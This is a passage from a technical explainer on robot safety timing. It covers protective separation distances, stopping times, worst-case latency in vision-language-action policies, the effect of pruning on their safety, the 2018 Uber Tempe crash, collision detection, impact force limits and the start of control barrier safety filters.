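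The stopping formula doesn't support a fixed limit of 30 milliseconds, because a slower check can be safe if the robot moves more slowly or has more room. Gaganam's design also leaves emergency stops to the existing safety controller, which has a cycle of 10 to 50 milliseconds. The fast processor could slow the arm earlier and avoid many of these stops. But an engineer who has to show that the arm will stop in time would still have to allow for the time the safety controller takes, unless someone had assessed the fast processor to the same standard.

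### Keeping the robot away from people

A person keeps walking while a robot reacts and brakes, so the robot needs more room near people than in front of a wall. Under a method called speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from anyone nearby. The formula for that distance used to be in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the international safety standard for installing industrial robots.

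For constant speeds and steady braking, Yang and colleagues give the protective distance as

$$S_p = (v_h + v_r)\,\tau + \frac{v_h v_r}{a} + \frac{v_r^2}{2a} + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The first term is the distance both travel during the reaction time. The second is the distance the person walks while the robot brakes, and the third is the robot's braking distance. $C$ allows for the distance a hand or arm can reach into the area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

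In their example, the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The last three terms, which are allowances, add up to 0.33 metres. The protective distance is 1.90 metres. The person's movement accounts for 1.12 metres, more than the robot's movement and the allowances combined. Every additional 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving.

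Even a check with no delay would leave a protective distance of 1.38 metres. Halving the robot's speed, with the original delay, reduces the protective distance to 1.21 metres because it shortens the braking distance and gives the person less time to approach.

Yang and colleagues apply the formula to a planned workstation with only 1.5 metres of space. The layout fails at the original speed. The designers could use better brakes, move the sensors, put up a barrier, or slow the robot to about 0.72 metres per second.

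A controller can repeat that last calculation while the robot is running, turning the measured distance $d_0$ into a speed limit. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, state the usual version, in which the person approaches at a constant speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a\tau)^2 + 2a(d_0 - C)} - a\tau - v_h$$

For their robot arm, a UR10e, they set a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a minimum distance $C$ of 0.25 metres. With the person 2 metres away, the arm may approach at up to 1.41 metres per second. At 1 metre the limit is 0.56 metres per second, and at 0.49 metres the arm has to stand still. If a slower check added 100 milliseconds of delay, the limit at 1 metre would fall by more than a third, to 0.36 metres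 per second.

This caution can make a robot very slow. When Parma and colleagues simulated the arm with recorded human movements, the conventional rule cut its speed to 15% of the planned value on average. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown on a production robot. Each link of the robot was surrounded by a sphere that grew as the robot sped up, and production took 11% longer than with no safety interventions. The difference probably depends on how often people came near, so neither figure predicts the slowdown elsewhere. The production system recalculated its distances every 0.1 seconds, and the reaction time has to include that interval because a person can walk 16 centimetres in it.

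Simpler installations use fixed zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes robot cells in which a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field. As a person crosses the warning field, the robot's speed falls linearly from normal to zero. This slowdown is easy to calculate, but engineers still have to make the zones large enough for the delay and the braking distance.

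### Stopping times of real robots

Published stopping times are harder to find than control rates. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) takes a stopping time of 0.15 seconds at medium speed from the data sheet of the UR5, a small robot arm. Adding a controller reaction time of 0.08 seconds gives a total of 0.23 seconds. If the arm moves at 0.3 metres per second, a hand approaches at 0.8 metres per second, and allowances add 0.12 metres, the protective distance is about 0.35 metres.

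That result depends heavily on the assumed hand speed, which the researchers chose to suit their small workspace. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning protective equipment, uses an assumed speed of 2.0 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm. At that speed, the same UR5 would need about 0.63 metres.

A data-sheet value also applies only to particular conditions, because an arm takes longer to stop when it is outstretched or carrying a heavy load. The deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared that Parma and colleagues used for the UR10e is a setting in their controller, not a measurement of the arm. The robot's instruction handbook is a better starting point than a number from a research paper. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard requires the handbook to give response times for safety functions and, where people share the space, stopping distances.

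Humanoids are harder to assess. The study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) works out where to put a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when somebody breaks one. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard as

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

$K$ is the approach speed, 1.6 metres per second for a walking person, and $T$ is the total time the system needs to stop. $C$ is eight times the amount by which the thickness of the smallest object the curtain can detect exceeds 14 millimetres. A machine that stops within 0.5 seconds, behind a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres thick, therefore needs to be at least 0.93 metres from the curtain.

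A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on where it is in a step when the stop order arrives. It may also be walking towards the curtain, in which case the two approach speeds add up. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time measured and restricts the robot's route and speed. It presents the result as a bounded value rather than a certified distance, because measurements can't rule out a slower stop in an untested posture.

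The same physics applies in a kitchen or a shop. However, Hartmann and colleagues note that ISO 10218-1, the standard that sets requirements for the robots themselves, does not cover household consumer products or service robots that deal with the public.

### Why the worst case counts

The average delay is a poor measure of safety because people can step in front of a robot at any moment. If a safety controller reads its inputs every 50 milliseconds, a stop signal that arrives just after a reading waits almost 50 milliseconds for the next one. A camera and a network can each add a similar wait, so the protective distance has to cover the case in which all these waits are long.

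Delays also vary from one cycle to the next, which engineers call jitter. One cause is programs sharing a processor or its memory. *Don't Run with Scissors* (Jabbour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots whose processor and graphics chip share 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory with the operating system and everything else the robot runs. A camera driver or a map update can therefore delay a safety check that was fast when it ran alone.

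The same researchers timed OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, on a more powerful computer, the Jetson Thor. One pass took 797 milliseconds on average, with a spread of about 26 milliseconds. A compressed version averaged 454 milliseconds, but its spread was slightly larger, at 31. A safety calculation needs the maximum time, which these figures don't include.

Developers often report the 99th percentile of a check's running time, the value that 99 of every 100 cycles stay below. Yang and colleagues call this a useful indicator but not a guarantee. A check that runs ten times a second and misses its deadline in 1% of cycles is late 360 times an hour. If those late cycles cluster when the scene is crowded and the computer is busy, the check will be late when it matters most.

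When network messages are lost, a check goes longer without fresh data. If a sensor sends a message every 20 milliseconds and three in a row go missing, the gap is 80 milliseconds. A common safeguard is a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if no valid message arrives by a deadline. A short deadline limits the danger but causes false stops during ordinary network trouble. If the deadline is long, all of it has to be counted in the reaction time.

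Old data is especially dangerous when it isn't marked as old. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 24 centimetres in 150 milliseconds, so a position measured that long ago can be wrong by that much even if the sensor was perfectly accurate. The check can allow for this if each measurement carries a timestamp. Yang and colleagues recommend recording these timestamps and a rule for when an observation or a proposed action expires.

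Delay and braking also vary as a robot ages or its surroundings change. Yang and colleagues return to their example, in which the protective distance was 1.90 metres, and make three parts of the system worse. An extra 60 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.16 metres, and less certain sensing adds 0.10. Reducing the braking from 2.0 to 1.2 metres per second squared adds 0.70, which brings the protective distance to 2.86 metres. If a person is 2 metres away, a check that still uses 1.90 metres lets the robot keep moving, although the robot is 0.86 metres too close.

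A robot's success rate may not reveal such a change. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a camera update leaves the success rate at 96% but raises the 99th percentile of the robot's delay from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. Yang and colleagues say the learned controller should then stop issuing commands unless a separate safety channel is still protecting people. When safety depends on a deadline, they want developers to either prove an upper limit on the delay or show that an independent fallback acts in time when the controller is late.

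### What action chunks add

Action chunks add their own delay. If a policy outputs 15 actions at a time and the robot carries out 15 a second, the robot moves for a second without a new decision from the policy. If a glass starts to roll just after the camera takes the picture for that chunk, the policy cannot react until it gets the next picture and computes a new chunk.

If the robot computes the next chunk while it is still carrying out the current one, the longest delay before the policy responds is

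$$T_{\text{policy}} = \frac{k}{f} + T_{\text{infer}}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions it executes from each chunk and $f$ is the number it executes per second. With 15 actions at 15 Hz and 100 milliseconds of computation, the delay is 1.1 seconds. A gripper moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 27 centimetres in that time. On average, the glass starts to roll halfway between two pictures, and the delay is 0.6 seconds.

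Executing only five actions before switching to a new chunk cuts the longest delay to 0.43 seconds. But a chunk can't be arbitrarily short. Yang and colleagues point out that it has to last at least as long as the next computation:

$$\frac{k}{f} \geq T_{\text{infer}}$$

Otherwise the robot runs out of actions, and its motion stalls or jerks. Combined with the previous formula, this condition means that the policy's longest delay is at least twice its computing time, however short the chunks are. A policy that needs 100 milliseconds to compute may take 200 milliseconds to respond, and one that needs 800 milliseconds may take 1,600.

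Black, Galliker and Levine proposed a way for a robot to switch between chunks without pausing or lurching in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). Their method, real-time chunking, computes a new chunk while the robot is still moving. It fixes the first actions of the new chunk to those the robot will carry out during the computation, then generates the rest to continue the same movement.

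This makes frequent replanning practical, which can shorten the policy's delay. However, the fixed actions still come from an older picture, and real-time chunking does not change them if the glass has rolled into their path.

A separate check can avoid the delay from chunks of actions if it has its own sensor data and can stop the robot partway through a chunk. A gate that examines each chunk only when it arrives still has the delay, because its result may be a second old by the time the robot carries out the last action. A gate in front of the servo should therefore test each action again with current data.

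### How long VLAs take to compute

On computers small enough for a robot, Jabbour and colleagues measured times well above the 50 to 300 milliseconds in Zhang and Deng's survey:

| Model | Computer | Full model | Language part pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Jetson Thor | 797 ms | 439 ms |
| WorldVLA | Jetson Thor | 2,817 ms | 1,488 ms |
| OpenVLA | Jetson Orin NX | Does not fit in memory | 1,546 ms |

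Part of the difference comes from how a model produces actions. Li and colleagues explain that OpenVLA and similar models generate an action piece by piece, like words in a sentence, so they take longer for a robot with more joints. Newer designs based on flow matching start from random numbers and turn them into a whole set of movements in a few steps. The times in the table therefore don't represent all current VLAs. However, a full OpenVLA on the Thor takes longer to finish one pass than a falling cup takes to hit the floor, which shows that a model can be too slow for the policy itself to serve as a collision check.

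### What compression did to safety

Developers can speed up a model and save memory by pruning it, which means setting some of its weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. Language models usually lose little accuracy when pruned. Jabbour and colleagues cite a result in which LLaMA-2-70B lost about 3% of its accuracy after a method called Wanda removed half its weights.

Researchers pruned two vision-language-action models (VLAs), OpenVLA and NaVILA, in the same way, removing two of every four weights. One pruning method, Magnitude, removes the smallest weights. Another, Wanda, also considers how strongly typical inputs activate each connection. The researchers then tested OpenVLA on tabletop tasks with a simulated arm and NaVILA on steering simulated legged robots through buildings.

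| Model | Version | Task success | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Full | 85.2% | 33.4% |
| OpenVLA | Magnitude | 0.0% | 46.4% |
| OpenVLA | Wanda | 0.0% | 51.6% |
| NaVILA | Full | 43.0% | 23.0% |
| NaVILA | Magnitude | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| NaVILA | Wanda | 0.0% | 46.0% |

The pruned policies kept moving. Had they stood still, they would have failed their tasks without hitting anything. For the arm, violations included collisions, exceeded joint limits and unsafe movement of objects. For the legged robots, the researchers counted collisions.

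They also tested a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to put an apple in a bin using a version of GR00T N1.7. Pruning the model reduced the robot's success rate from 90% to zero and led to unsafe behaviour in 90% of attempts. The robot hit the table or its own body, and its arms twisted into unnatural positions. Each version of the model had only ten attempts, so the percentages are rough, but the drop in success is too large to be chance.

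Jabbour and colleagues suggest that VLAs spread useful information more evenly across their weights than language models do. In language models, a few dominant patterns in each layer hold most of this information, so removing small weights does limited damage. In OpenVLA the information was spread over many patterns, and pruning removed part of each. The comparison fits the results, but it covers few models and doesn't prove that this spread explains the effect of pruning.

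Their repair method, GlueStick, compares each original layer with its pruned version. It compresses the difference into two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, and adds them back when the model runs:

$$h(x) = W_{\text{pruned}}\,x + A(B^{\top}x)$$

Across OpenVLA and WorldVLA, full pruning raised the share of unsafe episodes by 13.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points with GlueStick. The humanoid succeeded in 60% of its attempts. The researchers report that its safety recovered fully, though an occasional violation could easily go unseen in ten attempts. A small correction kept most of the gain in speed, with OpenVLA running 1.75 times as fast as the full model. Larger corrections restored more ability but ran more slowly.

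Other kinds of compression may do less harm. Storing OpenVLA's weights at lower precision barely changed its success rate on one set of tasks (84.8% instead of 85.2%), but that comparison doesn't include safety violations. Jabbour and colleagues measured speed and safety in separate tests, so their results don't show how many accidents a faster model would avoid. They do establish that a compressed policy needs new safety tests, even if the same compression is routine for chatbots.

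### The one-second delay in Tempe

Developers sometimes delay a check on purpose, because waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

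Uber had programmed the car to hold back its response for one second in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It called this feature action suppression. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour) when it hit her.

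The stopping formula gives a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour (69 kilometres per hour) when the software recognized the danger, and at that speed it would cover about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 26 metres, so even with immediate braking the car would have stopped slightly too late. But it would have slowed to about 25 kilometres per hour by the point of impact, and it would have arrived later, giving Herzberg more time to get out of its path. If the same braking had started a second later, the car would still have been travelling at about 64 kilometres per hour. This estimate ignores the time the brakes need to build up force.

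Instead of waiting or braking hard, the car could have braked moderately during that second, at 3 metres per second squared, and fully afterwards. It would then have reached the same point at about 49 kilometres per hour. Moderate braking is also much less dangerous than hard braking if the alarm is false.

The delay was one of several failures. The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was inactive while Uber's software was driving. Uber removed action suppression after the crash.

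In 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, adopted a rule that required nearly all new cars and light trucks to have automatic emergency braking by September 2029, and to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight. The rule tests whether the car avoids contact, so a manufacturer can include a pause for confirmation only if the car still stops in time. In its tests for false alarms, a car must not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate in the road or between two parked vehicles.

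## Detecting contact and limiting force

Keeping a protective distance works only if the robot's sensors detect the person in time. If somebody reaches in from a blind spot, the robot may not detect them until contact. The fastest checks respond to that contact. They run inside the motor loop, often a thousand times a second, and use force and motion measurements instead of camera images, so they don't have to wait for the policy.

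### The momentum observer

A push anywhere on a robot arm changes how the arm moves, so a program called a momentum observer can detect the push without sensors on the arm's surface. It predicts the arm's momentum from the joint torques and a model of the arm, compares the prediction with the measured motion, and attributes the difference to an outside force.

The model is the arm's equation of motion:

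$$M(q)\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\dot q + g(q) = \tau + \tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $q$ stands for the joint angles. $M(q)$ is the arm's inertia in its current posture, $C(q,\dot q)\dot q$ covers the forces that arise as the links swing around each other, and $g(q)$ is the effect of gravity. The joint torques are $\tau$, and $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ is the unknown torque from outside contact.

A program could solve this equation for $\tau_{\text{ext}}$ directly, but it would need the acceleration $\ddot q$. Most robots can only get that by differentiating the measured joint angles twice, which greatly amplifies noise. The observer uses the momentum $p = M(q)\dot q$ instead, which requires only the velocity. *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) gives the estimate as

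$$\hat\tau_{\text{ext}}(t) = K\Big[p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \big(\tau - g(q) + C(q,\dot q)^{\top}\dot q + \hat\tau_{\text{ext}}\big)\,dt'\Big]$$

The difference $p(t) - p(0)$ is the actual change in momentum. The integral is the change the model predicts, including the effect of any outside torque the observer has already estimated. The gain $K$ sets how quickly the estimate follows the true torque.

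If the model is exact, the estimate approaches the true torque exponentially, with a time constant of $1/K$, where $K$ is the gain. Suppose a collision suddenly adds 20 newton-metres at a joint and the threshold is 10. The estimate crosses the threshold after 7 milliseconds with a gain of 100 per second, and after 28 milliseconds with a gain of 25.

In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues tested this method on a 14-kilogram arm from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The program registered a collision when the estimate at any joint exceeded 10% of the maximum torque. They report that later versions worked with thresholds of 3 to 5%.

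The estimates also show roughly where the contact is. *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018) explains that a contact produces torque at the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact, but not at the joints beyond it. The exact point is harder to find. In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), a two-joint chain moving in a plane provides two torque measurements, but a contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position), so the researchers added a force sensor.

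### Other sensors and their detection times

Some robots calculate the joint torque from the motor current. This needs no extra hardware, but friction in the gears uses up part of the torque, and an error in the friction model looks like a contact. Torque sensors between the gears and the link, like those in DLR's arm, avoid most of this error.

A force sensor at the wrist measures contact at the tool directly, but gives no signal if the robot's elbow hits someone. A sensitive skin can detect contact on any link it covers and show where it is.

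| Robot | What it hit | Time to detect or react |
|---|---|---|
| DLR arm with joint torque sensors | A person's chest at 0.7 m/s | About 14 ms |
| Parallel robot with an observer | A traffic cone, at up to 0.9 m/s | 9–58 ms |
| Heavy mobile base with a torque sensor at the wheel | A 13.6 kg dummy at 0.22 m/s | 105 ms |
| Robot with sensitive skin | Collisions during a task | Up to 290 ms |

The last three rows come from *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms* (2015) and *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). These results can't be used to rank the sensors, because the robots, speeds and objects all differ. The parallel robot, whose several legs move one platform, stopped quickly enough to limit the force to 80 newtons in its 0.9-metre-per-second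 test, but it hit a traffic cone, which is soft.

A long reaction time may also mean that the contact was gentle, because a light touch takes longer to reach the threshold, if it reaches it at all. With the sensitive skin, reaction time and estimated force had a correlation of −0.86, and the average force was only 60 newtons when reactions took longer than 0.2 seconds.

### Setting the threshold

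The estimate should be zero when nothing is touching the arm, but imperfect models and sensors make it drift and jitter. Engineers usually record the estimate during a long period of motion without contact and set the threshold above the recorded values, according to *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019).

Picking up an object can invalidate the collision threshold. A one-kilogram can held 0.8 metres from the shoulder joint adds about 8 newton-metres of torque at that joint, and the observer registers this as a collision unless the software's model includes the can. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects needs either a higher threshold or a way to estimate each object's weight.

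Setting the threshold too low causes false stops, while setting it too high can let force build up before the robot responds. A higher gain $K$ speeds up detection but also lets more noise through, which causes false stops. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) tries to avoid this trade-off by adding inertial sensors, which measure the robot's motion directly.

Errors in the model of the arm change slowly, while a hard collision changes the torque within milliseconds. Haddadin and colleagues therefore filtered out the slow part of the signal, which let them halve the threshold to 5% of maximum torque. But the force on a trapped hand can also rise slowly, so the unfiltered estimate has to run alongside the filtered one.

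A fixed torque threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed contact force. A 10 newton-metre threshold is reached at 20 newtons if the force acts half a metre from the joint's axis, but only at 500 newtons if it acts two centimetres away. When a nearly straight arm pushes along its own length, the force passes close to several joints, so a large force can produce little torque at them. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, identify clamping near such postures as a serious danger even with light arms.

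In the sensitive-skin study, the contact threshold for each link varied with its speed or effective mass, so that slow or light links could tolerate firmer contact. The robot finished its task fastest when the threshold depended on effective mass and slowest with one uniform threshold.

### Stopping, going limp and backing away

After detecting a collision, a robot can hold its current position, go limp so that its motors support only its own weight, or move away from the force. Haddadin and colleagues compared these responses by driving DLR's robot arm at 0.4 metres per second into a spring-mounted sled that imitated a human arm.

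None of the responses reduced the first peak in force, which passed in less than 25 milliseconds. After that, stopping and backing away brought the force to zero fastest and pushed the sled only 10 to 12 millimetres, but the sled bounced back and hit the robot again. The limp arm pushed the sled further and took up to 400 milliseconds to bring the force to zero, though the arm lost contact less abruptly. The researchers recommend backing away first and then going limp.

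In further tests, the robot arm struck a person who stood relaxed and couldn't see it coming. At 0.7 metres per second, both stopping and going limp kept the force on the chest below about 75 newtons and brought it to zero within 100 milliseconds. When the robot hit the person's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, the first peak in force was again too short to reduce, but the force then fell to zero. The person could move away freely in these tests. If a robot traps someone's hand against a table, just stopping may leave the hand pinned.

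The same study describes a gentler response for deliberate touches. The robot stays on its planned path but changes how fast it moves along it:

$$t_i = t_{i-1} + f_s\,\Delta t$$

$\Delta t$ is the normal time step. As somebody pushes harder against the motion, $f_s$ falls from 1 to 0 and the robot slows to a stop. If they push harder still, $f_s$ becomes negative and the robot retraces its path. Above a higher threshold, it goes limp. Pushing one elbow of DLR's humanoid Justin slows its arms, hands, torso and neck together because they share a clock.

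### Why a hard impact is over too soon

Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger drove the DLR arm into a dummy's head at up to 2 metres per second at a car crash-test centre. The peak in force lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds. Because the joints are slightly springy, the torque at the joint sensors began to rise only when the peak was nearly over.

The researchers tried faster detection, using an acceleration sensor at the point of contact to trigger the response. The controller switched modes within a millisecond, but the dummy's injury values were the same as with no response.

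By a rough calculation, the motors are too weak to stop the arm in time. The arm acted on the head like a mass of about 4 kilograms. Stopping that mass from 2 metres per second in 5 milliseconds takes an average force of 1,600 newtons. The arm is built to carry 14 kilograms, which takes about 140 newtons. Even if the motors applied that force from the first instant, they would remove less than a tenth of the arm's momentum in those 5 milliseconds.

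The chest is softer and the trunk is heavy, so contact lasts longer and a fast response can reduce the force. For a hard impact, developers have to limit the force in advance. Haddadin and colleagues model the robot and the head as two masses with a spring between them, which gives a peak force of

$$F_{\max} = v\,\sqrt{K_c\,\frac{M_R M_H}{M_R + M_H}}$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed, $K_c$ is the stiffness of the contact, $M_R$ is the robot's effective mass at the point of impact and $M_H$ is the mass of the head. With a 4-kilogram head and the contact stiffness used earlier, 40,000 newtons per metre, the formula gives these values:

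| Robot and contact | Peak force |
|---|---|
| 4 kg arm at 0.5 m/s | 141 N |
| Arm half as heavy | 115 N |
| Extremely heavy robot | 200 N |
| 4 kg arm at half the speed | 71 N |
| 4 kg arm with padding that makes the contact four times softer | 71 N |

The impact force is proportional to the robot's speed but levels off as the robot gets heavier. For a head that can move freely, a robot with an effective mass of 17 kilograms produces 90% of the highest possible force at a given speed. Haddadin and colleagues compare being hit by an extremely heavy robot to walking into a wall at the same speed.

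Their tests with industrial robots of up to 2,350 kilograms supported this. At 2 metres per second, the probability of a serious head injury was at most about 0.15% according to a measure used in car crash tests. But that measure doesn't cover broken facial bones. In worst-case simulations, heavy robots could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. The low probability of serious head injury also applies only to blunt robots and people who aren't trapped.

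Padding spreads the same change in momentum over a longer time, which lowers the peak force. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares this to an airbag. A soft skin with sensors can reduce the first peak and trigger a response to any force that follows.

### Brief impact and clamping

If a robot hits a person's arm that is free to move, the arm accelerates away and the contact may end by itself. The peak force then depends mainly on speed, effective mass and padding. If the robot traps the arm against a table, each additional centimetre of travel adds 400 newtons at a stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) points out that clamping by a heavy robot is especially dangerous because the robot has a long braking distance. A United Auto Workers union report cited by Haddadin and colleagues indicates that most injuries from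 industrial robots involved clamping.

One collision can include both. When DLR's arm pushed the dummy's head at 0.2 metres per second, a short peak came first, and then the force bending the neck grew steadily. When the arm detected the collision and went limp, it prevented most of this second rise.

Safety standards have become more specific about these forces. The 2006 edition of ISO 10218 allowed people to work with a robot if the robot met at least one of three limits: a tool speed of 0.25 metres per second, a power of 80 watts or a static force of 150 newtons. Haddadin and colleagues considered these limits far too strict, partly because it takes about 1,780 newtons to create a 50% risk of breaking an elbow.

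However, a workplace needs a stricter criterion than whether bones break, since a robot that bruised somebody every day would also be unacceptable. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, describes the aim as keeping the effect of any collision at an "acceptable or tolerable level".

Newer limits differ by body part. Fraunhofer IFF's *Collision analyses for human robot interaction* describes an "anatomical atlas", compiled during work on the standards, that sets a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body. A robot has to stay within both limits, because the same force does more damage on a small area. A push of 100 newtons over 10 square centimetres is a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre, but the same push through a tool tip of half a square centimetre is 200 newtons per square centimetre. The sensitive-skin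 study used a force limit of 280 newtons, which shows the order of magnitude but doesn't apply to every body part or kind of contact.

Engineers test separately for a robot hitting a freely moving body part and for a robot trapping a body part. The European project COVR has a protocol for each, *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object*. Both protocols use an instrument that imitates the mechanical properties of the body and records the highest pressure. They cover robot arms in manufacturing, where engineers usually know the movements in advance. For a robot whose policy generates new movements, the tests would have to cover the worst speed and posture that its other checks allow.

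### Letting a slow model set the softness

A VLA runs too slowly to control contact forces, and the images it receives don't measure force. The humanoid policy described earlier gets a new image every 0.4 seconds, and in that time the force in the clamping example would grow by 200 newtons.

One solution is to let the slow model choose how soft the arm should be, while a fast loop produces the force. The fast loop makes the arm behave like a mass on a spring with a damper:

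$$\Lambda\,\ddot{\tilde x} + D\,\dot{\tilde x} + K_d\,\tilde x = F_{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the distance between the gripper and its target, $F_{\text{ext}}$ is the outside force, and $\Lambda$, $D$ and $K_d$ are the inertia, damping and stiffness the arm should appear to have. When the arm is almost still, the force equals stiffness times distance. If the stiffness in the clamping example falls from 2,000 to 500 newtons per metre, the force takes 1.2 seconds to reach 150 newtons instead of 0.3. A softer arm therefore gives the other checks more time, but it follows its path less accurately, so the best stiffness changes during a task.

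Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, add this to existing VLAs without retraining them. About once a second, a general vision-language model receives the images, the instruction and the measured forces. It decides whether the arm is moving freely, approaching something, in contact or retreating, and chooses a stiffness for each direction. The VLA outputs movements about three times a second, and the force loop runs at 1,000 Hz. That loop also applies its own correction:

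$$K_{\text{final}} = K_{\text{VLM}} \cdot \alpha, \qquad 0.2 \le \alpha \le 1$$

When the measured force exceeds a safe level, $\alpha$ falls and the arm softens at once, whatever stiffness the model chose.

Zhang and colleagues tested three VLAs on eight simulated tasks, such as opening drawers and inserting a peg. An attempt failed if the force exceeded 30 newtons in three consecutive readings. The adaptor raised average success from 9.86% to 17.29%, and the researchers report fewer failures from excessive force. They compared the complete adaptor with the original controllers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's choices and how much from the automatic softening.

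Kim, Ha and colleagues (*CompVLA*, 2026) trained a VLA to output the arm's stiffness. They recorded contact forces while people demonstrated each task by remote control, then used the recordings to calculate stiffness values for training that made the arm soft in the direction of contact and stiff in the others. The model also learns to place the arm's target position slightly beyond the surface, so that the virtual spring presses the arm against it. To press an eraser against a whiteboard with 10 newtons at a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the target has to be 2 centimetres behind the board. Once the model is trained, the robot can do this without a force sensor.

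In tests, a real Franka arm had to erase a whiteboard, tip a box and press a cup dispenser. An attempt ended if the arm's built-in safety stop detected excessive force.

| Policy | How it handles force | Average of contact tasks | Cup dispenser alone | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Not at all | 31.5% | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| TA-VLA | Uses joint torques | 26.5% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| ForceVLA | Uses force readings | 54.4% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
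| CompVLA | Outputs stiffness | 67.1% | 35.0% | 76.7% |

CompVLA was best on average but did worse than π0 on the cup dispenser, mostly because it missed the small button. The other policies often lost contact or pressed so hard that they tripped the safety stop. They all ran at the highest stiffness CompVLA could use, which put them at a disadvantage. In a smaller test, fixing CompVLA's stiffness at a moderate value reduced its success at tipping the box from 70% to 40%, but each setting had only ten attempts, so the difference is three successes.

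These results mainly concern task performance, and neither study measured forces on people. A survey by Kim and colleagues lists weak formal guarantees for tasks with a lot of contact among the field's gaps. Both designs also make the arm stiffest when it is moving freely, for accuracy, which is when an unexpected collision with a person is most likely. CompVLA's training targets come from measured contact forces, so they provide little guidance on how soft the arm should be before contact.

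A softer stiffness setting would not remove the first force peak of a hard impact either. In simulations of the DLR arm, reducing the joint stiffness left the peak force on the head practically unchanged, because the joints were already springy enough to separate the motors from the moving link. Variable stiffness can reduce the force of clamping and longer contacts, but the robot still needs a speed limit for hard impacts and a fast contact check that works even when the model sets the wrong stiffness.

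## Correcting commands before they reach the motors

A contact check responds too late to soften a hard impact, so the robot has to slow down beforehand. A safety filter can slow it by comparing each command from the policy with the distance to the nearest hazard and correcting any command that is too fast or points the wrong way.

### The safe set and the barrier condition

To build a filter, engineers first define which states are safe. They choose a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$, which covers the robot's position and the positions of things around it. The function is at least zero when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't, so the safe set is

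$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

For a mobile robot facing a wall, $h$ can be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. If the wall is 0.5 metres away and the margin is 0.2 metres, $h$ is 0.3 metres.

A robot can be inside the safe set and still be about to leave it at full speed. The filter therefore also limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

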